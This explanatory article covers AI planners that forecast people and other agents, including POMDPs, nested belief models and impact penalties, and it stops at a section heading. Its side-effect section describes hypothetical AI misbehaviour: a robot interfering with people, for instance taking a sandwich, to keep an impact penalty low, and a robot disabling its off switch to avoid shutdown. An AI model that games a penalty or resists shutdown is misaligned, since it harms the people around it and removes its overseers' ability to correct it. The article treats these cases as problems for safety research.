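# Can an AI's planning rely on simple models of what people and other agents will do?

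## Planning with a forecast of what others will do

A planner is an AI system that chooses its actions by forecasting the results of each one and comparing them. Chess programs and self-driving cars both plan this way. When people or other agents can affect those results, the planner also needs to forecast what they will do. It does this with a behaviour model, which predicts what another agent will do in each situation, or how likely each possible action is.

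Behaviour models are often crude. A robot may forecast that a pedestrian will keep walking in a straight line, or that a householder will take the shortest way to the kettle. Roboticists routinely face the question of whether planning can rely on such forecasts. The question also matters in AI safety, because several proposals for keeping an AI from doing incidental damage compare the world with a forecast of how it would otherwise have gone, and that forecast includes other people's actions.

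### One robot, one room

Take a household robot that has to carry a box across a living room to a cupboard while a person moves about the same room. The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines by five elements:

- The states are the possible arrangements of everything that matters: where the robot, the box, the person and the furniture are.
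- The actions are what the robot can do in one step, such as rolling forward or setting the box down.
- The transition function gives, for each state and action, the probability of every state that could come next.
- The reward is a number attached to each transition, say 1 for getting the box into the cupboard and 0 for everything else.
- The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward with every step of delay.

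"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. This assumes that the robot can observe the whole state. If it can't observe something relevant, such as what the person intends, the setting is partially observable.

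The discount factor can affect which route the robot chooses. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) calculates that with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. So if the robot can reach the cupboard in 15 steps past the kitchen door or in 17 steps round the sofa, it slightly prefers the route past the kitchen door.

For a small process with a known transition function, a computer can calculate the best policy exactly. A living room has far too many states for that, so planners use simulation instead. The basic unit is the rollout, a simulated continuation of events under a given policy. *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) describes the procedure. The planner starts a simulator in the current state and takes the action being tested. A fixed policy then chooses every later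 action up to a time limit, and the planner adds up the discounted rewards. Because transitions are random, the planner repeats the simulation many times and averages the totals. The rollout algorithm in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a survey of planning under partial observability, does this for every available action and then executes the one with the best average. A known weakness is that the algorithm will not find an improvement on the fixed policy if changing only the immediate action cannot produce one.

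In model-predictive control, a closely related method common in robotics, the planner searches over whole sequences of actions, carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this structure crucial because new observations let the controller correct its planning errors.

### The person inside the transition function

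The five elements leave no separate place for the person. Her position is part of the state, but her choices have to go somewhere. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, describe the household case in a way that makes the gap plain: the state changes under the joint actions of robot and user, and the user follows a policy of her own in pursuit of goals such as setting the table or watering the plants. The robot controls only its own half. To get a transition function it can plan with, a designer fills in the other half with a behaviour model and averages over it:

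P(next state | state, robot's action) = Σ P(next state | state, robot's action, person's action) × P(person's action | state)

The sum runs over everything the person might do. The first factor describes the physics, such as where things end up if the robot rolls forward while she steps left. The second factor is the behaviour model. After the summation, she is no longer a separate decision-maker in the problem, so any single-agent method can be applied to it.

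In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained an AI to play a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. They put a learned model of a human player in the game and treated its choices as part of the game's dynamics, so that the AI could learn as though it were the only player.

A small change in the forecast of the person can reverse a plan. Suppose she is standing near the kitchen door, and a collision with her subtracts 1 point from the robot's score (ignoring the discount for simplicity). If the behaviour model gives her no chance of stepping into the robot's path, the short route scores 0.86 and the robot takes it. If she steps into its path in 5 rollouts out of 100, the short route's average drops to 0.81, and the robot goes round the sofa instead. The break-even point is a little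 under 2 in 100. These numbers are invented, and real margins may be larger. But the robot compares the routes only in simulation, so a mistaken forecast of the person distorts the scores in a way that can't be detected from the scores themselves.

### Simple kinds of behaviour model

The constant velocity model is about the simplest possible forecast of movement. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) take a pedestrian's displacement between the last two observed positions and repeat it for every step of the forecast. Their forecasts ran for 12 steps, or 4.8 seconds. If someone moved half a metre in the last observed step, the model predicts that they will be six metres further along the same line at the end. The model needs no training and uses no information about walls, destinations or other people.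 It cannot predict curved paths or sudden sharp turns, though Schöller and colleagues point out that a pedestrian's earlier motion gives no sign of a sudden sharp turn.

A fixed script predicts what people will do from a timetable rather than a straight line. If a person cooks at six and eats at seven, the robot schedules its chores around those times. *HINT-Plan* (Liu, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work on robots' task planning around people often specified the human agenda in advance, an assumption it calls "rather implausible in real applications". A looser kind of script comes from observed routine. *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a household system that forecasts which objects people will use. Its core n-gram Markov models estimate the next event from the last few, so if the kettle has usually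 followed the mug, they predict the kettle after a mug. The system adds a language model for uncertain cases, so it does not rely purely on a script.

Behaviour cloning learns to forecast actions from many recorded examples, each pairing a situation with the action somebody took in it. Ordinary supervised learning fits a function that predicts the action from the situation. For *Overcooked*, that function takes a description of the kitchen and returns a probability for each of six actions: moving in each of four directions, doing nothing, and "interact".

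How elaborate a cloned model can be depends on its data, which are often scarce. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games between pairs of people for each kitchen layout. They split these between two models, one for training the AI player and one for standing in for a human when testing it. Because they had so little data, they described the kitchen to the models through hand-designed features. The cloned players still sometimes got stuck repeating a useless action, such as walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made them act randomly when stuck. They call the model unsophisticated, so it counts as a simple model here, although it has more adjustable parts than a straight line.

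The noisy-rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, starts from what the person wants. Bobu and Scobee (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace it to econometrics, where it described choices among a handful of separate options, and they doubt that it carries over well to continuous movement. It is common in robotics all the same. On this model a person usually picks good actions and sometimes picks worse ones, and the worse an action is for her, the more sharply its probability falls:

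P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of an action is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. The value of an action is how well the person can do, by her own standards, if she takes it now and acts as well as possible afterwards. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses the model for a small drone flying around a walking person. There, the value of each step the person takes is minus the sum of its length and the straight-line distance still to go.

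Put the person in the living room four metres from the kettle, and let her choose among three steps of one metre each. A step towards the kettle has a value of −4 (one metre walked, three to go). A step sideways has a value of about −5.1, and a step away has a value of −6. What the model forecasts now depends on β:

| β | Towards the kettle | Sideways | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
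| 1 | 68% | 22% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

At β = 0, the values drop out of the formula and the person moves at random. As β grows without limit, she becomes perfectly rational and always takes the best step. In between, β sets how much worse than the best step a mistake must be before the model treats it as rare. The size of β depends on the units of value. If the same distances are measured in centimetres instead of metres, β must be a hundred times smaller to give the same forecast.

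The model describes a particular person only through β and the value function, which may itself have very few parameters. *SHARP* (2021), on planning for automated driving near a human driver, builds the driver's value function by using a single number to set the mix of two possible intentions, keeping to the left lane or keeping to the right one, both at 30 metres per second.

To forecast more than one step ahead, the planner applies the formula again from every position the person could have reached, weighting each by its probability. The forecast spreads over more of the room the further ahead it goes. Fisac and colleagues' drone looks for a path with at most a 1% probability of colliding with the person. The accuracy of that figure depends on the value function used in the forecast. In one of their scenarios, the person steps off the direct line to avoid coffee on the floor. The model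 doesn't include the spill, so with a high β the forecast stays concentrated on the line she has just left.

### Side effects and the penalty for them

A forecast of the person's movements can keep the robot from bumping into her, but it doesn't protect her belongings. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes longer and the reward doesn't include the vase. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list everything it might harm.

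A negative side effect is a change to the surroundings that the task did not require and that people do not want. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects cases from real and imagined deployments. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it finished its cycle. A self-driving car that has learnt to yield to pedestrians may still drive fast through a puddle and soak them. Some of these effects can be reversed, as when somebody repaints a scuffed wall, but others, such as a broken vase, are permanent.

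To avoid harmful side effects, such as soaking pedestrians, an AI has to forecast how its actions will affect other people. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as "a proxy for the thing we really care about", which is avoiding negative externalities, or costs that fall on others. A side effect that everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented. Ideally, they would want an AI to understand all the other agents around it, including humans, and not harm their interests. In 2016 they thought practical systems were a long way from having a model rich enough for that.

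The stand-in has the attraction that a designer can write it down without knowing anybody's interests. An impact penalty is a term in the AI's objective that lowers its score for changing the world relative to a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step the agent receives the task reward minus a weight times the deviation of the actual state from a baseline state:

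total reward = r(s, a) − λ × d(s′; b)

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that results, b is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ is the weight. (Krakovna and colleagues write the weight as β, which would collide with the β of the noisy-rational model.)

The weight lets the robot avoid needless damage but still do damage that the job requires. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 points for each breakage. If the vase is on its 15-step route, that route now scores 0.76 and the way round the sofa scores 0.84, so the robot goes round the sofa and leaves the vase intact. An omelette worth 1 point still scores 0.9 after the penalty for the eggs, so the robot cooks it.

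Penalties differ in how they measure d and in what they take as the baseline. One obvious baseline is the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. The person would still have moved the vase or eaten the omelette, and the planner can only predict those actions with its behaviour model.

### Four responses

Nobody in this literature claims that the simple models are true of people. Fisac and colleagues write that "no model is ever perfect", and the dispute is over how designers should handle the imperfections.

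One camp would keep the simple models, arguing that they forecast well enough and that more complicated models often do no better. A second would replace them with richer models learned from data on how people and other agents behave. A third would accept that any forecast will sometimes fail and have the planner allow for errors, for instance by keeping a wider distance from a person who stops behaving as predicted. A fourth would change the planner's objective so that a good score depends less on predicting others.

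## When another agent can be treated as part of the environment

Averaging over another agent's possible actions works if their probabilities depend only on the state and the planner can see that state. An automatic door meets both conditions, but a colleague running her own errand usually doesn't. The problem is harder when the other agent acts on hidden facts, harder still when it learns, and hardest when it acts on a prediction of what the planner will do.

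### An agent that responds only to what the planner can see

Suppose a robot is moving down a corridor towards someone standing in a doorway. Whenever a robot is within two metres, she waits with probability 0.7 and steps out with probability 0.3. If she waits, the robot always gets past. If she steps out, it gets past half the time. Averaged over her two actions, rolling forward succeeds with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The planner can use that number in the same way as it would use the chance of a wheel slipping.

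Another agent can be unpredictable and still be treated as part of the environment. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that in a Markov decision process, an agent may be very uncertain about the effects of its actions but never about its current state. The cloned *Overcooked* players of Carroll and colleagues fit this description because they respond only to the visible kitchen. Real players may not fit it, since they also have plans that can't be seen in the kitchen.

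### An agent with a hidden goal

Now suppose the woman in the doorway steps out only when she is on her way to the printer. The robot can see where she is standing but not where she is going. The probability that she steps out can therefore differ between two situations that look identical to the robot.

The standard tool for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds two elements to the ordinary process:

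- The observations are the things the planner might perceive.
- The observation function gives, for each action and resulting state, the probability of each observation.

The planner cannot choose actions by looking up the state, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After each action it passes the old belief through the transition function to predict the new state. Then it weights each predicted state by the probability of what it actually observed, and rescales so that the total is 1:

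new belief(s′) ∝ P(observation | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief(s)

Here a is the planner's action, s′ is the new state, and the sum runs over every state s that could have preceded it. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that if the belief is computed correctly, no further data about earlier actions and observations would improve the planner's estimate of the current state. They also warn against acting on only the most probable state, because a lost agent may do better to ask for directions, and it can only work that out if it tracks its own uncertainty. A POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, so the planner can compare asking with moving on the same scale.

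A person is crossing a hall with one door on the left and one on the right, and a robot's goal is to leave by whichever door she isn't using. The planner gives each door a prior probability of 0.5 of being hers. In its behaviour model, each of her steps goes towards her door with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2. She takes two steps to the left. The probability of those steps is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if she is heading for the left door and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if she is heading for the right. The equal priors cancel, so the probability that she is heading for the left door is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

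The robot does better if it watches before it moves. Suppose it scores 1 for choosing the free door and 0 for the other. If it chooses immediately, it scores 0.5 on average. If it waits one step and then takes the door she stepped away from, it is right 80% of the time and scores an average of about 0.79, after a discount of 0.99 for the delay.

A designer could instead average over the two goals once and put the result in a fixed transition function. The planner would then forecast a left step with probability 0.5 every time, however many left steps it had seen. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, object to ordinary POMDPs on similar grounds. If the other agent appears only as noise in a static transition model, the planner can't update its model of that agent during repeated interactions. Including the goal in the state solves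 this problem in the hall, as long as the list of goals is right.

### A goal that the model omits

Suppose the person has a letter to post. The letterbox is on the left wall, four steps away, and afterwards she will leave by the right door. The planner's model includes the two doors but not the letterbox.

| Steps seen so far | Belief in the left door | What she is doing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Setting off for the letterbox |
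| 2 left | 94% | Walking to the letterbox |
| 4 left | 99.6% | Posting the letter |
| 4 left, 2 right | 94% | Walking to the right door |
| 4 left, 4 right | 50% | Still walking to the right door |

By the time she posts the letter, the planner puts the probability that she will use the left door close to 1, but she is going to use the right door. The planner therefore sends the robot to the right door, where she will get in its way. Each step she takes to the right cancels the evidence from one step to the left, so the planner returns to even odds only when she is back where she started.

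More observations made the planner more wrong because the update divides all the probability among the goals on its list. If the true goal is missing, the probability goes to whichever listed goal fits best. On the way to the letterbox, the left door fits very well, so the planner has no sign of a problem. On the way back, the fit becomes poor, and the eight steps together have a probability below 1 in 1,000 for either door. But the belief is now 50:50, as it was before she moved. A planner can separately calculate how well its whole model fits, but its belief about the doors doesn't show how good that fit is.

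Adding the letterbox to the list helps even if the planner assigns it a low probability. If the letterbox has a prior of 0.1 and each door 0.45, and she would step towards the letterbox with the same probability of 0.8 if that were her goal, then after four left steps the planner assigns 82% to the left door and 18% to the letterbox. It still favours the wrong goal, but the 18% is enough to make a cautious route worthwhile.

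Planning with a list of possible behaviours and a belief over them has a history in game theory, where each behaviour is called a "type". In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) analyse when beliefs about types become correct, when they may fail to, and when an agent can complete its task optimally even though its types are inaccurate. In the hall, for instance, a robot that only has to cross the right-hand side within the next two steps loses nothing by thinking she is heading for the left door when she is heading for the letterbox, because both goals keep her out of its way for long enough.

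### Recent planners for hidden intentions

Work from 2025 and 2026 on crowds and traffic commonly treats other people's intentions as hidden. In *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that must catch up with a moving person in a crowd, such as a doctor walking between patients' rooms. Their method is close to the two-door example. The robot sees everyone nearby without error, but it cannot see where they are going. For each new person, it starts by treating every destination on a finite list as equally likely. After each movement, it shifts probability towards the destinations that best explain that movement. To save computation, it includes only the nearest people in its search.

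In simulations with up to 200 people, Gupta and colleagues compared a planner that fixed its path first and then adjusted its speed with one that chose steering and speed together. The two did about equally well in thin crowds. In the densest crowd, the fixed-path planner had a safe-interception rate 31 percentage points lower and took 44% more time. Both planners used the same beliefs about people's goals, so the gap reflects the value of flexible steering, not of inferring goals. This suggests that good beliefs about people's goals are of limited use to a planner that can't steer freely in response.

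Road traffic has the same structure. In *Dream to Drive with Predictive Individual World Model* (2025), the planner observes two seconds of each vehicle's positions and headings, while the drivers' intentions are part of the hidden state. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) represents an intention as a whole future trajectory. A learned predictor supplies several plausible trajectories for each road user, and the car compares nine manoeuvres against them over the next eight seconds. Because the predictor is trained on data, no designer has to list the possibilities, but it can still leave out what a driver is about to do.

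Some planners choose actions that help them learn what another agent intends. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) models other drivers as having intents such as yielding, merging aggressively or cruising neutrally, and has the car make moves designed to reveal which one applies. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review, describes a similar approach for a robot carrying an object with a person, where the robot can turn the object slightly and feel how the person responds. According to the review, exact POMDP solutions are too complex for humanoid robots because the beliefs often have many continuous dimensions, so designers rely on approximations.

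Sometimes even the person's position is hidden. In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) simulate pedestrians who emerge suddenly from behind an obstruction. Their planner keeps beliefs about several possible intentions, and can reset them under certain conditions and inject new hypotheses. They report significantly fewer collisions than with reactive, rule-based or reinforcement-learning controllers. Resets and injections stop a belief from settling permanently on one explanation, as it does in the letterbox example. However, an injected hypothesis still has to come from something the designer thought of.

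### An agent that learns

In the corridor example, suppose a woman who works there meets the robot every day. At first she steps aside for it 90% of the time. After some weeks she has learnt that the robot always stops for people, and she steps aside only 30% of the time. The corridor looks the same and the robot takes the same action, but the probability of getting past has changed, so the planner's averaged transition function has drifted. Researchers call such a setting non-stationary, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) classifies algorithms by how they cope with it.

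Collecting more data doesn't always help. If the robot has recorded 50 meetings from the early period and 50 from the later one, its overall estimate is 60%, which was not her rate in either period. Using only recent meetings would make the estimate more current, but also noisier because it would rest on less data. With the last 20 meetings, the estimate would be close to her later rate of 30%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

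A change in someone's policy is also hard to distinguish from an accident. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies this problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each intended move has a small probability of flipping. With a flip rate of 10%, two players who both intend to cooperate appear to do so in only 81% of rounds. In 18%, exactly one of them seems to defect, and in 1% both do. The planner knows the flip rate but has to learn during play how the opponent reacts. A single defection might be a slip or the first sign of a policy that the planner hasn't learnt yet.

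A learner can still follow a fixed rule. The woman in the corridor may have applied the same rule throughout, such as "step aside less often for things that have always stopped". Someone who knew that rule and her full history of meetings could forecast the fall from 90% to 30%. On this view, her rule hasn't changed, and her memory is another hidden fact, like the destination of the person in the hall. The planner's designer might know the learning rule if the other agent is a computer program, but would have to guess it for a person.

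### An agent that models the planner

The person in the hall may also be watching the robot. If she thinks it is going to the right door, she may choose the left one, so the robot also has to predict what she expects it to do.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended the POMDP to settings with other agents. In an interactive POMDP, each state combines a physical state with a model of the other agent. That model may be simple, such as one in which every action is equally likely. Or it may be an "intentional" model, in which the other agent has beliefs and preferences and acts rationally on them. Those beliefs may include beliefs about the planner.

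To keep the nesting finite, they build it up in levels:

- A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everyone else as noise.
- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about level-0 models of the other agent.
- A level-2 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about models of the other agent up to level 1, and so on upwards.

In the hall, a level-1 robot might reason that the person believes the left door is locked, so she will go right. A level-2 robot could reason that she expects the robot to go right, so she will go left. To update its belief, the robot has to predict what she does by solving her decision problem, and work out what she has probably seen and how that has changed her belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither agent can read or directly alter the other's mind, so each can influence the other's beliefs only by changing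 something the other can observe.

A two-agent game illustrates the benefit. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. An agent gains 10 points for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens for a growl. When it listens, it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Both agents play at once, and whenever either opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a random door again, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. A door usually creaks when the other agent opens it, which gives each agent a clue to what the other has done.

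A planner that treats the other agent as noise assumes that, on every turn, the agent has an 80% chance of listening and a 10% chance of opening each door. The level-1 planner does better by considering what the other agent knows. In a three-turn game, it starts with no information about the other agent's beliefs, listens once, and hears a growl on the left and no creak. It then predicts a 96.6% chance that the other agent will listen next, a 0.9% chance that it will open the left door, and a 2.5% chance that it will open the right. The right door is more likely because the other agent has probably heard the growl on the left too. Since the tiger will probably stay where it is, the planner can combine one growl with the next. If it hears a creak instead, it discards what it knew and starts listening again.

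With only one turn, modelling the other agent's mind makes no difference. With two or three turns, the level-1 planner, which does model the other agent's mind, has a higher expected score. But Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculated those scores from the planners' own models, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when the level-1 planner's model of the other agent is wrong.

The computation required grows exponentially with depth. If the planner considers M models at each level and reasons to level l, it has to solve on the order of M to the power l POMDPs. Ten models at each of three levels would mean about a thousand. Each POMDP is also hard to solve. Nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for a finite number of steps, and no algorithm can solve every case when the number is unlimited. Infinitely nested beliefs also create problems of self-reference, because the planner would have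 to model the other agent's model of the planner. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude that an agent limited to a finite level can always meet a more sophisticated one whose strategy it fails to predict.

A planner can reduce computation by simplifying its model of the other agent. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent's intention as though the setting were fully observable, which makes the planning problem solvable in polynomial time. The approximation is good when the agents have accurate sensors and precise control of their movements. It is less suited to predicting someone who acts on a mistaken belief, such as a person who walks to a locked door because she thinks it is open.

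Language models offer a less formal approach. *BeliefNest* (2025) is a simulator connected to the video game *Minecraft*. It records what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs, and turns these records into prompts for a language model. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can plan actions that give others a particular belief, without using conversation to persuade them. The agents send characters to different rooms to control what each one sees. The best current models can do this, and they succeed more often when the belief isn't deceptive. This is evidence that they can reason about what others will come to believe in a small simulated setting, but it doesn't establish that their forecasts remain accurate when the other characters are planning around them in turn.

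### Adding the hidden facts to the state

One could object that all this partial observability comes from a poor choice of state. If the person's goal, memory and beliefs affect what happens next, the designer could include them in the state. The next state would then depend only on the present state and the actions, as a Markov decision process requires.

Other agents can be treated mathematically as part of the environment. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) fix the policies of all agents but one and add everything those other agents have done and observed to the state. The result is a Markov problem with a single decision-maker. A fixed policy can map histories to actions in any way, so even a learning algorithm counts as one. The drift in the corridor disappears because a woman who has met fifty obliging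 robots is in a different state from one who has met none.

But this single-agent problem is a POMDP, because the planner can't see the other agents' histories. Including a fact in the state makes the next state easier to predict only for a planner that knows the fact, and the robot in the hall doesn't know the woman's goal. It sees her in the same spot whether the state includes "heading left" or "heading right". If it could see her goal, it would choose the free door every time without waiting.

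A better version of the objection is that the planner can treat its own belief as the state and so solve a fully observable problem. This works because the planner knows its belief and, as Kaelbling and colleagues note, beliefs themselves follow a Markov process. In the hall, the state would be the visible positions plus the probability of the left door. But the number of dimensions grows with the number of hidden possibilities, which makes an exact solution impractical in most real settings. The belief is also only as good as the model that produced it. In the letterbox example, the planner's belief of 99.6% is wrong even though the planner knows exactly what that belief is.

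The number of possible histories is also a problem. If another agent has five possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, it has 50 possible histories after one step and more than 300 million after five. Oliehoek and colleagues compare planning on this scale to carrying a table with somebody while reasoning about how their brain works and every image they see.

### Keeping only the influence that matters

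People don't model everything about each other when they carry a table together, and a planner may not need to either. In an example from Oliehoek and colleagues, a waiter doesn't need to know how the cook prepares each dish if he knows how long it will take. Their method, influence-based abstraction, specifies when a planner can replace a full model of the other agents with a compact predictor of their effects and lose nothing.

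The planner first divides the world into a local part, which it keeps in its model, and the rest. The local part must include everything that directly affects the planner's rewards or observations. Next, the planner identifies the influence sources, u, which are the outside facts and actions that directly affect the local part. Then it looks for a set D of local facts, past or present, such that once it knows D, the rest of its local history would not improve its forecast of u.

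The influence is the probability of each value of u given D. With x for the local state, the planner can use it to build a smaller transition function:

P(x′ | x, a, D) = Σ P(x′ | x, a, u) × P(u | D)

This is the same kind of averaging as in the corridor, with D added to keep the information the planner needs. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that, over a finite number of steps, the best policy in the smaller model scores exactly as well as the best policy in the full one.

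In one example, a satellite can plan a route for a rover on Mars. The satellite's decision depends on its battery, and it may save power for other rovers, but the rover's model can leave all of that out. To predict whether a route will arrive, the rover only has to remember whether one has already arrived and, if so, when. A household robot might be in a similar position if a person affects its work only by opening and closing the kitchen door. If her habits depend only on the time of day and whether the door is open, a predictor with very few parameters is exact. If she also shuts the door after finding scuff marks on the kitchen floor, D has to include the scuff marks.

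So a behaviour model can be simple without being inaccurate. But the guarantee depends on calculating the predictor from the other agents' true policies, and if the person changes her habits, the planner needs a new one. Oliehoek and colleagues also say that computing the influence exactly generally requires a series of difficult inferences about everything the planner's model was meant to leave out.

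In practice, designers therefore learn the predictor from data. *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (2020) trains a neural network in advance to predict the influence sources. It then combines the network with an accurate simulator of the local part, so the planner doesn't have to run a slow simulation of the whole world for every rollout. Oliehoek and colleagues report that such learned predictors can improve performance when the planner has little time to choose an action. However, learned predictors are approximate, and *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) warns that they may give the planner inaccurate transitions and so lower the value of its plans.

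The planner's reward also affects what it can safely leave out. Suppose a vase stands in a room that the robot can't see into, and the robot is rewarded only for delivering a box elsewhere. An exact local model can omit the vase and the people who might move it. If the designer adds a penalty for changes anywhere in the house, the vase affects the reward, and the planner has to forecast what those people will do with it.

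## How penalties for side effects depend on forecasts of other agents

The easiest baseline for an impact penalty is the state of the room when the robot starts. The planner can record that state, so it doesn't have to predict anything. But people also change the room. If someone eats a sandwich, the penalty counts the missing sandwich against the robot. The robot can avoid this penalty by taking the sandwich away before the person eats it. Stopping an event only to keep the impact penalty low is called interference.

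Designers can avoid this by comparing the room with the result of a baseline policy, which usually means doing nothing. She would have eaten the sandwich anyway, so the robot isn't penalised for the missing sandwich. But the behaviour model now has to predict both what people will do if the robot acts and what they would have done if it hadn't. Once the robot has acted, the planner can check only the first prediction by watching what happens.

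Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task method all rely on such a comparison. They differ in how they measure the gap between the real state and the baseline, and in where they require forecasts of other people's behavior.

### Relative reachability

The penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 measures how many options the robot has lost. It is based on the reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y). This is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the robot needs to get from x to y by the best route, and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of 0.95. A state the robot can never get to has a reachability of 0.

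The planner works out the reachability of every possible state from where things actually stand (s′) and from the baseline state (b). It then averages the losses:

d(s′; b) = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s′; y), 0)

If the robot has made a state easier to reach, that state counts as zero, so gains can't cancel losses.

Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements, each five steps away, and four of them include an intact vase. If the robot breaks the vase, the reachability of those four drops from 0.95 to 0, and the penalty is 4 × 0.95 / 10 = 0.38. A cruder penalty would depend only on whether the robot can still return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues reject this cruder penalty because it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

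If the owner was about to throw the vase away, the four arrangements are out of reach in the baseline too, so the robot incurs no penalty for breaking it. The robot can therefore break a vase she meant to keep, without penalty, if the behaviour model wrongly predicts that she will throw it away. If the model instead wrongly predicts that she will keep it, the robot incurs a penalty when she throws it away, which gives the robot a reason to stop her.

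Other people also affect reachability. The robot can put a chair back in its place within five steps only if nobody is sitting on it. So to calculate R, the planner has to forecast what people will do later, as well as what they would have done by now.

The 2018 experiments couldn't show the effect of forecasting errors, because Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to predict what would happen if the AI did nothing. Their method of estimating reachability also assumed that nothing happened by chance. A perfect model is a reasonable choice for their purpose, which was to isolate the incentives that different penalties create.

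### Attainable utility preservation

A penalty can measure how well the AI could pursue a range of other goals, instead of counting reachable states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) call this attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency*. They reason that spilt paint gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designer should have specified. An AI that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will therefore probably keep its ability to pursue the right one.

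The designer gives the AI a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the AI estimates Q_i(s, a), the most discounted reward it could collect under that function if it took action a now. It compares this with the value of doing nothing for one step, written ∅, and adds up the differences:

score = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, and λ is the weight, as before. Dividing by the total value of doing nothing keeps the penalty on a sensible scale. Turner and colleagues used 30 random reward functions by default but found that five were enough.

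The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the AI's ability to pursue goals. An AI that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and Turner and colleagues wanted this gain to count as an impact.

Other people's behaviour affects every Q_i, although the formula doesn't mention them. For example, how well a robot could keep a table clear depends on how often somebody puts things on it. If the robot learns these values by trial and error, it doesn't need a separate behaviour model, because the values already reflect how people behaved during training. The values are still forecasts, though, and will be wrong if people start to behave differently.

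The one-step comparison also misses delayed effects. Suppose an engineer will switch a robot off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and one auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step the robot stays on. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is based on this difference of 1 point, although the difference between staying on and being switched off is 250.

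Turner and colleagues solve this with rollouts. The planner simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps. It also simulates doing nothing throughout, and compares the values at the end of the two simulations. In this example, the simulations would show the idle robot being switched off. But a rollout needs a model of what happens next, so the planner again has to predict what the engineer will do.

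Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Two of their five tests included a person. In one, the AI had to reach a goal without bumping into someone pacing back and forth. In the other, it had to avoid blocking a pallet on its way to someone. A planner that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five tests. A version that used learned values and no model passed both tests with people but failed a shutdown test like the engineer example. A version that used the starting state as its baseline blocked the pallet. So learned values can be enough when people behave regularly. The planner's success doesn't show how it would perform with a faulty model of the person.

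### The future-task method

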